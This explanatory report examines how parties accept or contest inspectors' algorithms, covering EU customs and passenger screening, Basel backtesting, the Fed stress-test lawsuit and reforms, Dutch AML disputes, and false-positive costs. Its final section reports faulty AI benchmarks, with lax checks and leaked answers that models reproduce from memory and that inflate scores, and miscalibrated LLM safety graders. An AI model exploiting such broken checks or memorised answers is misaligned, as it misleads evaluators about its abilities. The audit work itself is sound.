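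Governments can get into trouble for selecting too few shipments to check. In *Judgment in Case C-213/19 Commission v United Kingdom* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Britain had failed to stop fraud with undervalued textiles and footwear from China, and that it should have taken account of the risk profiles that the European Commission and the EU's anti-fraud office had recommended. Customs duties help to fund the EU's budget, so other member states had an interest in how strictly British officers checked imports.

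### When the score is about a person

A dispute over selection itself did reach the EU's highest court, in a case about airline passengers. Under an EU directive, governments automatically compare booking data with police databases and fixed criteria to look for people involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the system.

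In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that when staff reviewed the people flagged by automated processing in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were wrong matches. When customs uses DATE to check 10 per cent of goods, a similar share of the flagged consignments, four in five, involve no fraud.

Traders and passengers reacted very differently to similar error rates. A false flag on a container delays the goods and adds a storage bill, while a false flag on a passenger may do no visible harm, because staff can dismiss it before anyone approaches the traveller. Passengers nevertheless had stronger grounds for complaint. The flag linked them to terrorism or serious crime, the system processed data about everyone who flew, and they got no benefit comparable to the faster clearance offered to traders. The group that sued was also defending a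 principle and, unlike traders, did not need to stay on good terms with an inspector.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union let the directive stand but confined it to what is strictly necessary. Without a terrorist threat, for instance, a country may not extend the system to all flights within the EU. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, the judges required staff to review every match individually, under clear and precise rules. They also barred governments from using self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". The judges worried that people flagged by an opaque program might have no effective remedy in court, because nobody could work out why it had flagged them.

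The judgment concerns passenger data and does not govern cargo. If a similar rule applied to customs, the original DATE might pass, because officers could approve the trained model once and leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues simulated a version whose weights change every week, so someone would need to review each update. Those reviews would improve accountability but delay the model's adjustment when smugglers change their methods.

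## Why did banks accept a statistical test of their own models but sue over the regulator's?

Banks often write part of the algorithm used to judge them. Under an international standard from 1996, a bank can measure the risk of its trading with its own model, and its supervisor then uses a simple statistical test to check whether the model's forecasts came true. Large American banks have accepted that test for decades. In December 2024 their trade groups sued the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, over a different algorithm, the models behind its annual stress test. The comparison is informative because some banks face both algorithms under the same supervisor.

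### One bad day in a hundred

The standard comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on common rules. In 1993 the committee proposed its own formula for the capital banks must hold against trading losses. According to an early paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, many banks argued that their own models were far more accurate and that measuring the same risk in two ways would be costly. The committee studied the banks' models during 1994, found the results reassuring enough, and decided to let supervisors approve the models.

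A bank has a reason to make its own model optimistic, because lower loss forecasts mean it must hold less capital. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) deals with this by comparing the forecasts with the results. Each day the bank forecasts its value at risk, a loss that trading should exceed on only one day in 100. If the forecast is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, that day counts as a breach. The supervisor counts the breaches over 250 trading days, about a year, in which an accurate model should have two or three.

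The bank's capital charge is normally its average value at risk, restated for a ten-day period, times a multiplier. The multiplier rises with the number of breaches:

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The steps in the multiplier come from a short calculation. Five breaches in 250 days is 2 per cent, which suggests that the bank's "99 per cent" forecast covers only 98 per cent of days. If losses follow a bell curve, the 99 per cent loss is 1.13 times the 98 per cent loss, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.40. This brings the capital back to roughly what an accurate model would have required.

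The test makes many mistakes, because 250 days contain so few bad ones. If each day has the same chance p of a breach, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k breaches is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding these up gives the chance that a model lands in each zone.

| Days the forecast really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
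|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 98% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

An accurate model therefore ends up in yellow or red about 11 per cent of the time. If 50 banks all had accurate models, the test would flag five or six of them every year. A model that covers only 97 per cent of days, and so produces three times as many breaches as it should, stays green about 13 per cent of the time.

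Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other. If yellow began at seven breaches, the test would flag 1.4 per cent of accurate models, but 37 per cent of the 97 per cent models would pass. More data would help more. Over 1,000 days, a line at 16 breaches would flag about 5 per cent of accurate models and miss fewer than 1 per cent of the 97 per cent ones. But 1,000 trading days take about four years, and a bank with a bad model would be trading with it in the meantime and would probably replace it before the test was finished.

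### What happens to an unlucky bank

The committee knew these error rates and published them with the rule. It accepted them, but limited the consequences of most flags and gave banks a chance to explain. A bank in the yellow zone has to account for its breaches, and the supervisor weighs the reasons. The most serious is a mistake in the bank's systems, such as an overseas office that reports its positions wrongly. A model that measures some instruments too roughly is less serious. The bank may also have changed its positions during the day, which a forecast made the evening before cannot capture, or it may have been unlucky.

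The bank carries the burden of proof. In the yellow zone, the multiplier normally rises unless the bank persuades the supervisor that the model is fundamentally sound. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that something is wrong with the model and raises the multiplier almost automatically. The red-zone rule is strict, but an accurate model reaches that zone only about once in 4,000 years if breaches are independent.

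Breaches are not always independent. A market crash can push every bank's losses past its forecast for several days running, which makes honest banks look as bad as careless ones. After the turmoil of March 2020, the European Union passed a law that allowed supervisors to disregard breaches from 2020 and 2021 if they did not result from flaws in the model. The Basel Committee had foreseen the problem in 1996, when it allowed leniency after a sudden change in market behaviour, provided the bank quickly updated its model.

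The penalties are also modest. Suppose a bank's average ten-day value at risk is $200 million. In the green zone, it holds $600 million in capital against trading losses. Five breaches raise this to $680 million, and ten raise it to $800 million. The bank still owns the extra $80 million to $200 million but cannot use it for other purposes.

Some banks have nevertheless tried hard to avoid a breach. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canadian banks and found two breaches, where accurate forecasts would have produced about 74. Excessive forecasts raise a bank's capital charge every day, so these banks were apparently willing to hold more capital to avoid the supervisor's questions, although some of the excess may have come from crude methods of adding up risks. The test does not penalize excessive forecasts. It also ignores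 the size of a breach, so a loss just above the forecast counts the same as one five times as large.

Today's version keeps the three zones but adds tests. Banks now calculate trading capital from the average loss on the worst 2.5 per cent of days, and the base multiplier is 1.5 instead of 3. The additions to the multiplier have shrunk in proportion, so five breaches still raise it by 13 per cent. According to Better Regulation's *MAR32 Internal models approach* (2020), which reproduces the Basel text, both the whole bank and each trading desk that wants to use a model must pass a backtest. Each of those desks also faces a "profit and loss attribution" test, which checks whether the risk model leaves out something that matters by comparing its daily gains and losses with those in the system the bank uses to price its trades.

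A desk that fails can lose the right to use its model and have to apply the regulators' standard formula instead. This is a heavier penalty than a higher multiplier, so the threshold is more generous. The desk fails only if it has more than 12 breaches of its 99 per cent forecast in a year, or more than 30 of a 97.5 per cent forecast. An accurate model has about two chances in a million of failing the first of these tests. The generous threshold also makes that test weak at detecting inaccurate models, since a desk whose 99 per cent forecast covers only 97 per cent of days would fail it just 4 per cent of the time. The Basel Committee's *MAR99 Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still covers desk-level tests, including which trading results a desk should compare with its forecast.

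### From a recession on paper to a capital requirement

Stress tests, by contrast, use the regulator's models. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, Congress required the Fed to test large banks every year against a severe recession. The Fed writes a scenario and applies its own models to detailed data that the banks submit about their loans and trading positions.

In 2026, as Sweet (2026), in *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks*, reports, the scenario had unemployment reaching 10 per cent, house prices falling by 30 per cent and shares by 58 per cent. One group of models converts these figures into loan losses. For many types of loan, the calculation is

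expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

The predicted default rate and the share of money lost on each default both increase as unemployment rises and house prices fall. If a bank has $100 billion of mortgages, and the models predict that 4 per cent will default and that the bank will lose 30 per cent of the money on each of those, the predicted loss is $1.2 billion. Other models estimate trading losses and the revenue the bank would still earn. The Fed uses the same models for every bank, so identical loans produce the same predicted loss whichever bank owns them.

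The result feeds directly into a capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula:

stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

All three terms are percentages of the bank's assets, which regulators weight by risk. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of capital, a ratio of 12 per cent. The models project $30 billion of losses and $15 billion of revenue to offset them, so its capital falls to $45 billion, or 9 per cent. It also plans to pay $2.5 billion in dividends, or 0.5 per cent. Adding that to the fall of 3 percentage points gives a buffer of 3.5 per cent, which the bank must hold on top of the 4.5 per cent minimum for all banks. If it falls short, it faces restrictions on dividends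 and bonuses (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

In this example, every extra dollar of projected loss adds a dollar to the capital the bank must hold. If the models had projected $5 billion more in losses, the bank would need $5 billion more capital, which is more than 60 times the $80 million that five breaches added in the backtesting example.

The stakes vary between banks, though, because the buffer cannot be lower than 2.5 per cent. In 2026 the average capital ratio of the 32 tested banks fell by only 1.6 points, from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent. For a bank with that result and dividends worth 0.6 per cent, the formula would give a buffer of 2.2 per cent, but the bank would still have to hold 2.5, so a small error in the models would not affect it. Banks well above the floor, such as Goldman Sachs with its large trading business, have the most to gain or lose.

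Nobody can count the breaches of a stress test, because the hypothetical recession hardly ever happens, and never in the form the Fed described. A bank that thinks the models exaggerate its losses therefore cannot prove it with a year of results. It can only dispute the data or the equations, and until recently it could not see all the equations.

### Appeals that sometimes worked

The Fed had disclosed a good deal before the lawsuit. It published the scenarios each February, described the models in general terms and, from 2019, gave estimated loss rates for different kinds of loan. A bank could guess roughly how its mortgages would fare but could not reproduce its own result. Part of the secrecy was deliberate, since a bank that knew the equations might buy whatever they treated too kindly. (Economists have modelled when such secrecy helps a supervisor, which matters for the later question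 of what a party needs to see.)

A bank had 15 days after receiving its buffer to ask the Fed to reconsider it. In 2020, the first year of the new requirement, five banks asked, including Goldman Sachs, and the Fed turned them all down. Goldman tried again in 2024, when its buffer was due to rise from 5.5 to 6.4 per cent. The Fed adjusted how it treated certain past expenses and lowered the figure to 6.2 per cent. On Goldman's risk-weighted assets of nearly $700 billion, that reduced the capital requirement by about $1.4 billion. In 2025 Morgan Stanley got a larger reduction, from 5.1 to 4.3 per cent.

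These appeals gave banks a real but narrow way to contest their results. Goldman knew its own accounts better than the Fed did, so it could explain why some of its past costs were a poor guide to the future. It was much harder to argue that an undisclosed coefficient was wrong. The Fed also decided the appeal against its own calculation, and even after the successful appeal, Goldman's buffer was 0.7 points higher than the year before.

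### The lawsuit

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the stress test, publish its models and seek public comment on them. The Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio trade groups still sued the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* explains that the groups faced a January deadline and wanted to keep the right to sue in case the changes fell short. No bank sued in its own name, so none had to openly fight a supervisor that examines it all year.

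Their legal argument was about procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to publish most binding rules in draft and consider public comments. The groups argued that the models in effect set new capital requirements every year, so the Fed had to publish them for comment too. Banking Dive quotes their complaint that the Fed's models were "adopted in secret" and produced "vacillating and unexplained requirements". The groups also said the volatility made it harder for banks to use their capital efficiently, for example to lend to small businesses.

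In March 2025 the groups asked for a judgment without a trial, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*. American Banker's *Banks move for speedy end to Fed stress test lawsuit* reports that they wanted a ruling by 31 October, in time for the 2026 test. By May they had joined the Fed in asking the court to pause the case. As part of that request, the Fed agreed to disclose its models and take comments on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, according to National Mortgage News' *Stress-test suit pause lets all sides fight another day*.

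The proposal followed in October 2025. In a statement published with it, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the Board had made its commitment "in an effort to avoid litigation" (Federal Reserve, 2025). FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* also quotes her regret that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". The Fed released full documentation of the models for the 2026 test and asked whether it should also write the models into its regulations. That would give banks the strongest assurance about the method, but the Fed would then have to amend a regulation to correct an equation.

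### A test that did not count

The Federal Reserve (2026) could not take the comments into account in time for the 2026 test, so it announced in February that it would leave each bank's existing buffer in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with revised models. It still ran the test in June. In *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, Campbell (2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, and that their buffers stayed the same.

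Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, dissented. He had opposed public comment on the models because he expected it to make the tests stagnate, and he wrote in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that "this outcome is occurring today". The freeze partly supports him, since the Fed had new information about each bank and did not use it. But it was a one-year measure during a change of system. His worry will have a stronger basis if the Fed later finds a serious flaw in a model and delays fixing it to avoid another round of comments.

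The freeze probably did not favour the banks as a group, either. The mild June results would have lowered some banks' buffers, so those banks gave up a year of lower requirements to get a procedure they wanted.

In a September 2025 speech reported by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, Barr also argued that the case for more transparency leaves out how much the Fed already disclosed. He credited the tests with helping to raise large banks' capital ratios from 5 per cent to 12 per cent or more. Supporters of more transparency respond to the fear of gaming by saying that examiners will watch for changes in banks' portfolios. That may work for one bank that suddenly buys a lot of a favoured asset, but it will be harder if many banks drift the same way over several years, because each will look normal beside its competitors.

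He defends only part of the old arrangement. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that he would make the tests nonbinding and raise minimum capital requirements instead. The Fed could then change its models freely, because a surprising result would lead to questions rather than a higher capital requirement. Banks would avoid the volatility they complained about, but they would have to meet higher minimums.

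### The final rules

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr voting against. The Fed will take comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models, and will average each bank's results over two years. The most detailed account is Bao's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks instead of one, and the worse result will count. Averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has had a chance to comment on.

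The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone should reduce volatility by a similar amount. The buffer will depend on the mean of this year's result and last year's. Next year, a new result will replace the older of the two, so the mean will change by half the difference between them. If results vary randomly around a stable level, the typical change is half what it would be without averaging. The drawback is that when a bank really becomes riskier, its buffer also reflects only half the increase at first.

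No court has ruled on whether the old test was legal. CFi's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (5 December 2026), a report from another Chinese financial site, said the trade groups had decided to withdraw the suit because, they said, the Fed now discloses the models' equations, variables and coefficients before the test, asks for banks' views, and averages the results. The case therefore looks set to end without a precedent, and a future Fed that wanted to return to secret models would face the same legal argument again.

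The groups are still asking for changes. The Fed is taking comments on the model of income from sources other than interest, such as investment banking, wealth management and credit-card rewards, and the groups have suggested improvements to it. Goldman had to make roughly this kind of argument privately and in 15 days, but banks can now read the equation first.

### A bank that defended its own model

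In a Dutch case, the roles were reversed, and the supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), objected to a bank's algorithms. Bunq, an online bank in Amsterdam, used its own automated methods to check customers for signs of money laundering, and DNB thought they were inadequate. Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of its relationship with a new customer, but does not specify how. DNB wanted bunq to gather more information from customers when they opened an account. Bunq preferred to infer what it needed from the data it had, and then monitor how customers used their accounts.

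Both methods have an obvious weakness. A launderer can lie on a form, but a model that learns from an account's activity has little to go on until some of the money has moved. (Such monitoring also raises many false alerts, whose cost belongs with the wider question of who pays for a false positive.)

In October 2022 the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled for bunq on this point, because the law required a result but left the method to the bank, and DNB had not shown that bunq's method failed to achieve it. But the tribunal agreed with DNB that bunq had done too little to find out where some higher-risk customers, including people in prominent public positions, had got their money.

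The tribunal in effect put the burden of proof on the supervisor, whereas under the Basel rule a bank in the yellow zone has to prove that its model is sound. The difference makes sense given what each supervisor can observe. Anyone can count trading losses the next day. Successful money laundering stays hidden, so DNB had no agreed test that bunq's model could fail and could only compare bunq's method with the one it preferred. Although bunq won the argument about its method, DNB still faulted its results, fining it 2.6 million euros in 2025 for not properly investigating warning signs in a number of customer files from 2021 and 2022.

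### Ownership, disclosure or money

Ownership of a model may matter to banks mainly because the owner knows how it works. A preference for their own models is the simplest explanation for the contrast, and it fits bunq and the lobbying that led to the Basel rule, but it doesn't fit the backtest. The committee chose the 250 days, the zones and the penalties, and banks accepted a test designed entirely by their inspectors. The trade groups also decided to drop their suit while the Fed kept full ownership of the stress-test models. Large banks already run their own stress tests under the Fed's scenarios, and the trade groups did not sue to make the Fed use those results instead.

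Disclosure is a better explanation. The backtest has been public since 1996, and a bank can work out its zone by hand. The trade groups sued over the secrecy of the Fed's models and gave publication as a reason for withdrawing the suit, even though the Fed expected no material change in the overall level of capital. But two facts suggest that disclosure is not the complete explanation. The Fed kept its models secret throughout the 2010s, and no trade group sued. And in 2023, banks lobbied and advertised against American regulators' proposal to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent, even though every formula in it was public.

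Banks accepted the test of their own models but sued over the regulator's because the regulator's puts much more money at stake. Since 2020 the stress test has directly affected each bank's capital requirement, and billions of dollars can depend on the result, while a yellow result in a backtest costs far less. Money doesn't explain why the groups waited more than four years after that change to sue. The law probably explains part of the delay. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, and the Fed cited the changing legal landscape when it announced its reforms.

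Money and disclosure are also hard to separate, because the groups' two complaints, secrecy and volatility, were largely about the same cost. A bank that cannot predict its next buffer has to hold spare capital in case the buffer rises. If the bank in the example above keeps one percentage point spare, that is $5 billion it could otherwise lend or pay out. Publishing the equations and averaging the results can free some of that money even if the average requirement never changes.

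The evidence best suggests that banks choose which algorithms to fight by how much money is at stake, and that disclosure is one of their terms for stopping. But they may have settled because Bowman's Fed was friendlier to them than Barr's had been. A better test will come when a published model, applied correctly, gives a large bank a much higher capital buffer. New requirements are due in 2027. If the bank then disputes particular equations through the comment process, disclosure has changed how banks treat the Fed's models. If its trade group goes back to court, secrecy was probably never the main grievance.

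## How much does a false positive cost, and who pays?

Even a test with a low false alarm rate can be wrong about most of the parties it flags. Suppose an inspector tests 10,000 traders, of whom 1 per cent cheat. The test catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest traders. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest traders, so only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15 per cent, are correct. In general,

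share of flags that are correct = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of parties that cheat (the base rate), d is the detection probability and f is the false alarm rate. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The test catches every cheat | 17% |
| The test flags only 1% of honest traders | 48% |
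| 10% of traders cheat | 67% |
| 0.1% of traders cheat | 2% |

Flagging fewer honest traders reduces the share of false flags much more than catching the last few cheats does. The base rate of cheating matters most, which is awkward for successful regimes. When inspections deter cheating, a larger share of the flags fall on honest traders.

Inspectors can improve these odds by testing again before they accuse anyone. If the 585 flagged traders take a second test with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 81 cheats and about 25 honest traders. About 77 per cent of the traders flagged twice are cheats, but the second test clears nine cheats that the first one caught.

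### Twelve tests a year

Repeated testing hurts honest parties if a single alarm is enough to get them into trouble. An honest plant that faces twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, has a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm during the year.

This is why designers of sequential tests, such as those for near-real-time accountancy, fix the false alarm rate for the whole year. To keep the yearly rate at 5 per cent, each monthly test can have a rate of only 0.43 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the alarm threshold is 2.63 standard deviations, compared with 1.645 for a monthly test with a 5 per cent rate. A sudden loss that the 5 per cent test would catch in the month it happened 90 per cent of the time would be caught that month only 62 per cent of the time. This makes it harder for the IAEA to meet its goal for separated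 plutonium, which is detection within a month.

### When an honest party gains by accepting

A simple sum, which does not come from any published model, shows when an honest party is better off accepting an inspector's algorithm:

expected cost of false alarms + expected cost of disclosure + daily burden < benefit of accepting + cost of refusing

Suppose a trader can join a scheme that offers faster clearance in return for monthly checks. Each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, which costs $20,000 in delays and lawyers, so the expected cost is $12,000 a year. A 1 per cent chance that the trader's price list leaks, causing $500,000 of damage, adds $5,000, and record-keeping adds $25,000, for a total of $42,000. In return, the trader gets faster clearance worth $40,000 and keeps a customer worth $10,000 a year who would leave if the trader refused to join. Joining therefore leaves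 the trader $8,000 better off. The table shows how much each figure can change, with the others held fixed, before that gain disappears.

| Figure | In the example | Trader stops gaining at |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate per check | 5% | 8.3% |
| Cost of each false alarm | $20,000 | $33,000 |
| Chance of a leak | 1% | 2.6% |
| Record-keeping | $25,000 | $33,000 |
| Benefit of faster clearance | $40,000 | $32,000 |
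| Cost of refusing | $10,000 | $2,000 |

An inspector who wants the trader to join can therefore change any of several figures. Basel's graduated penalties reduce the cost of each false alarm without making false alarms less frequent, and an information barrier reduces the chance of a leak.

The last row shows why a trader's acceptance of an algorithm is weak evidence that the algorithm is accurate. If the trader would lose a licence worth $1 million a year by refusing, it would be better off joining even if all twelve checks raised false alarms.

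The sum uses averages, but a small firm that can afford $12,000 a year may not survive two false alarms in one month. It also counts only the costs to the party that decides, which is a serious omission when that party can pass the cost of a false alarm to somebody else.

### Sixteen million alerts

Banks do this when they look for money laundering. The law requires them to monitor their customers' payments, so they act as inspectors of their customers. The Dutch banking association, NVB, gives the example of a typical rule that raises an alert if a cash deposit exceeds 10,000 euros. An employee reviews the alert and either drops it, looks further into the customer, or reports the matter to a government financial intelligence unit, which passes reports on to investigators.

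Most alerts are false positives. A paper published by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, gives a false positive rate of roughly 70 to 95 per cent, and *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a Columbia University white paper, puts the average at about 90 to 95. Some of the most detailed American figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that later sued the Fed. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked whether law enforcement followed up on their reports, the median follow-up rate was 4 per cent. If that rate held at all 19 banks, law enforcement followed up on about one alert in 600.

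Some of the other 599 customers may have done something wrong. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and they may ignore a good one because they are busy. Police in Europe investigated only one in ten of the nearly one million transactions that banks flagged in 2014, according to an analysis by the EU's police agency reported in BusinessLIVE's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017). These percentages measure how much the authorities use bank reports, and nobody knows what share of the flagged customers had done nothing wrong.

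Official figures make the reports look more useful. American financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. The tax authority's criminal division opened 11.7 per cent of its investigations that year because of a suspicious activity report or another filing under the same law. In 88.6 per cent of the cases it opened, such filings existed on the main suspect. The reports thus seem to help more with existing cases than with finding new ones, although a filing's existence does not prove that it helped. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that most law enforcement agencies did not record whether the reports were useful, so banks could not learn which alerts to stop raising.

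According to *From recovery to balance*, by the Dutch central bank (DNB), banks and other businesses reported 1.23 million unusual transactions in 2021, and the country's financial intelligence unit classified about 97,000 of them, or 8 per cent, as suspicious. The rate was 18 per cent for banks and 2 per cent for cryptocurrency businesses. The overall rate was low partly because Dutch law requires businesses to report "unusual" transactions, while most countries require them to report suspicious ones.

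### Who pays for the alerts

Banks pay the staff who check for money laundering. Dutch banks employ some 13,000 of them full time, roughly a fifth of all their staff, at a cost of 1.4 billion euros a year, according to DutchNews' *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025). Banks filed 263,000 reports in 2021, when costs were about the same, which works out to more than 5,000 euros per report. The true cost of a report is lower, because the money also pays for identity checks and for repairing old customer files. At 11 American banks that GAO reviewed, reporting accounted for 28 per cent of compliance costs on average.

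Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives the banks' estimate of the time needed per report as 21.41 hours and FinCEN's as 1.98. By the banks' estimate, the 640,000 reports from 2017 would have occupied about 6,900 people for a year, about half of the 14,000 whom the 19 banks employed on such work. By FinCEN's, they would have occupied about 600. The banks' estimate fits the staffing better, but both it and the staffing figure come from the banks' lobby group.

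Customers have to do extra paperwork and sometimes lose their accounts. DutchNews quotes an estimate that the extra paperwork costs companies and individuals one billion euros a year. DNB found that the four largest Dutch banks dropped 7,700 customers in 2021 because of laundering or terrorist-financing risks and turned away roughly 7,000 more. The 7,700 were 0.17 per cent of the banks' business customers and 0.02 per cent of their private ones. DNB saw no sign that banks were excluding whole categories, since these customers came from many economic sectors. But DutchNews reports that people in cash-based trades and people with foreign backgrounds have had particular trouble getting accounts. The figures on dropped and rejected customers do not separate those who were laundering money from those who were not.

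A bank has good reason to raise alerts that its customers would think excessive. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, and a bank can expect to pay far more for missing a launderer than for flagging an honest customer. Suppose that missing a launderer costs a bank 1 million euros on average and reviewing an alert costs 500 euros. The bank then saves money by raising an alert whenever the chance of laundering is above 1 in 2,000. At that threshold, 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged customers would be innocent, and the bank's calculation leaves out the time and reputation they lose.

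Banks think the balance is wrong too, mainly because of their own costs. DutchNews reports that Jaap van der Molen, ABN Amro's head of financial crime, called the system a "negative business case" because the authorities seized only about 400 million euros in criminal assets in 2024. Comparing costs with seizures leaves out the crimes that the checks prevented, which nobody can count. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed rules that would judge banks' programmes by how well they prevent illicit finance, rather than by technical compliance alone.

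Dutch banks also expect artificial intelligence to replace about 2,600 of the jobs within two years. A better model could spare innocent customers by raising fewer false alerts, but cheaper reviews alone would lead banks to flag more of them. If the cost of a review fell from 500 euros to 50, the bank in the example would gain from an alert even if the chance that the customer was guilty were only 1 in 20,000.

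### Tests with wrong answers

Tests of AI models also produce false positives and false negatives, sometimes because the questions are faulty. A typical benchmark gives a model hundreds of tasks and compares its answers with a key, or runs its code through automatic checks. If the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure. This makes a model look less dangerous than it is in a test of hacking skill, and less careful than it is in a test of safe medical advice.

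The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had overly strict checks and leaked answers. OpenAI had helped to create it by having three experts review each problem and filtering out the bad ones. The company later audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had serious faults. Some checks, for instance, required a function name that the task never mentioned. All the leading models it tested could also reproduce some of the original tasks or solutions from memory, which raises scores.

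OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, but the best models passed 80.3 per cent of all the tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to get that score, so many of the faults must have helped models or at least not stopped them. Some checks were so lax that incomplete work passed. A company's acceptance of a test evidently doesn't prove that the test is good, even when the company has expert staff and uses the results in its own safety decisions.

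Other recent audits also found many faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to a set of very hard math problems that experts wrote and vetted. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used AI agents to recheck the answers in a medical benchmark. *Jais 3* (2026) reports an audit of 15 benchmark sets used to evaluate an Arabic-language model.

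| Test | Faulty items |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 59% of the 138 audited, chosen because a model often failed them |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | About 30% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 42%; 135 problems corrected and 12 removed |
| MedCalc (clinical calculations) | 27% of 1,047 flagged as likely wrong |
| 15 benchmark sets for Arabic | 5% of 69,168; 0.6% to 18% by benchmark |

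The rates aren't directly comparable, because some auditors checked every problem and OpenAI checked only those most likely to be faulty. Hard tests seem to have the highest share of faulty problems, perhaps because few people can check the answers. This is bad for safety work because only hard tests can still measure what the strongest models can do.

### Graders that misjudge

Many safety tests have no answer key, so when an evaluator asks a model for something harmful, a second language model decides whether the reply was dangerous. *SARSteer* (2025) compared such a grader with human judges on 500 replies. The grader wrongly called 43 safe replies unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. In all 43 cases, the tested model had clearly refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that graders also overrate the harm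 in replies that promise dangerous content without providing it, such as one that announces a step-by-step guide and then stops.

Other graders err in the opposite direction. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested how well graders judge whether replies respect human rights, and most of them missed violations more often than they raised false flags. The ratio also depended on the instructions. One grader, Fanar, missed about fourteen violations for every false flag with one set of instructions, twenty with another, and five when the instructions included worked examples. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders recognise violent content fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

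An overall accuracy figure can hide these biases. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader of legal answers agreed with humans 88.3 per cent of the time. But it rejected 15 per cent of the answers that humans thought correct, and accepted only 3 per cent of those they thought wrong.

Some apparent false alarms, however, are due to the human label. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had people re-examine 25 answers that graders had flagged but the reference labels had cleared. The grader had found a real error of a different kind in 22 of them, the label was wrong in two, and one case was unclear. None was clearly a false alarm, so a developer who wants to overturn a flag should not assume that the label is right.

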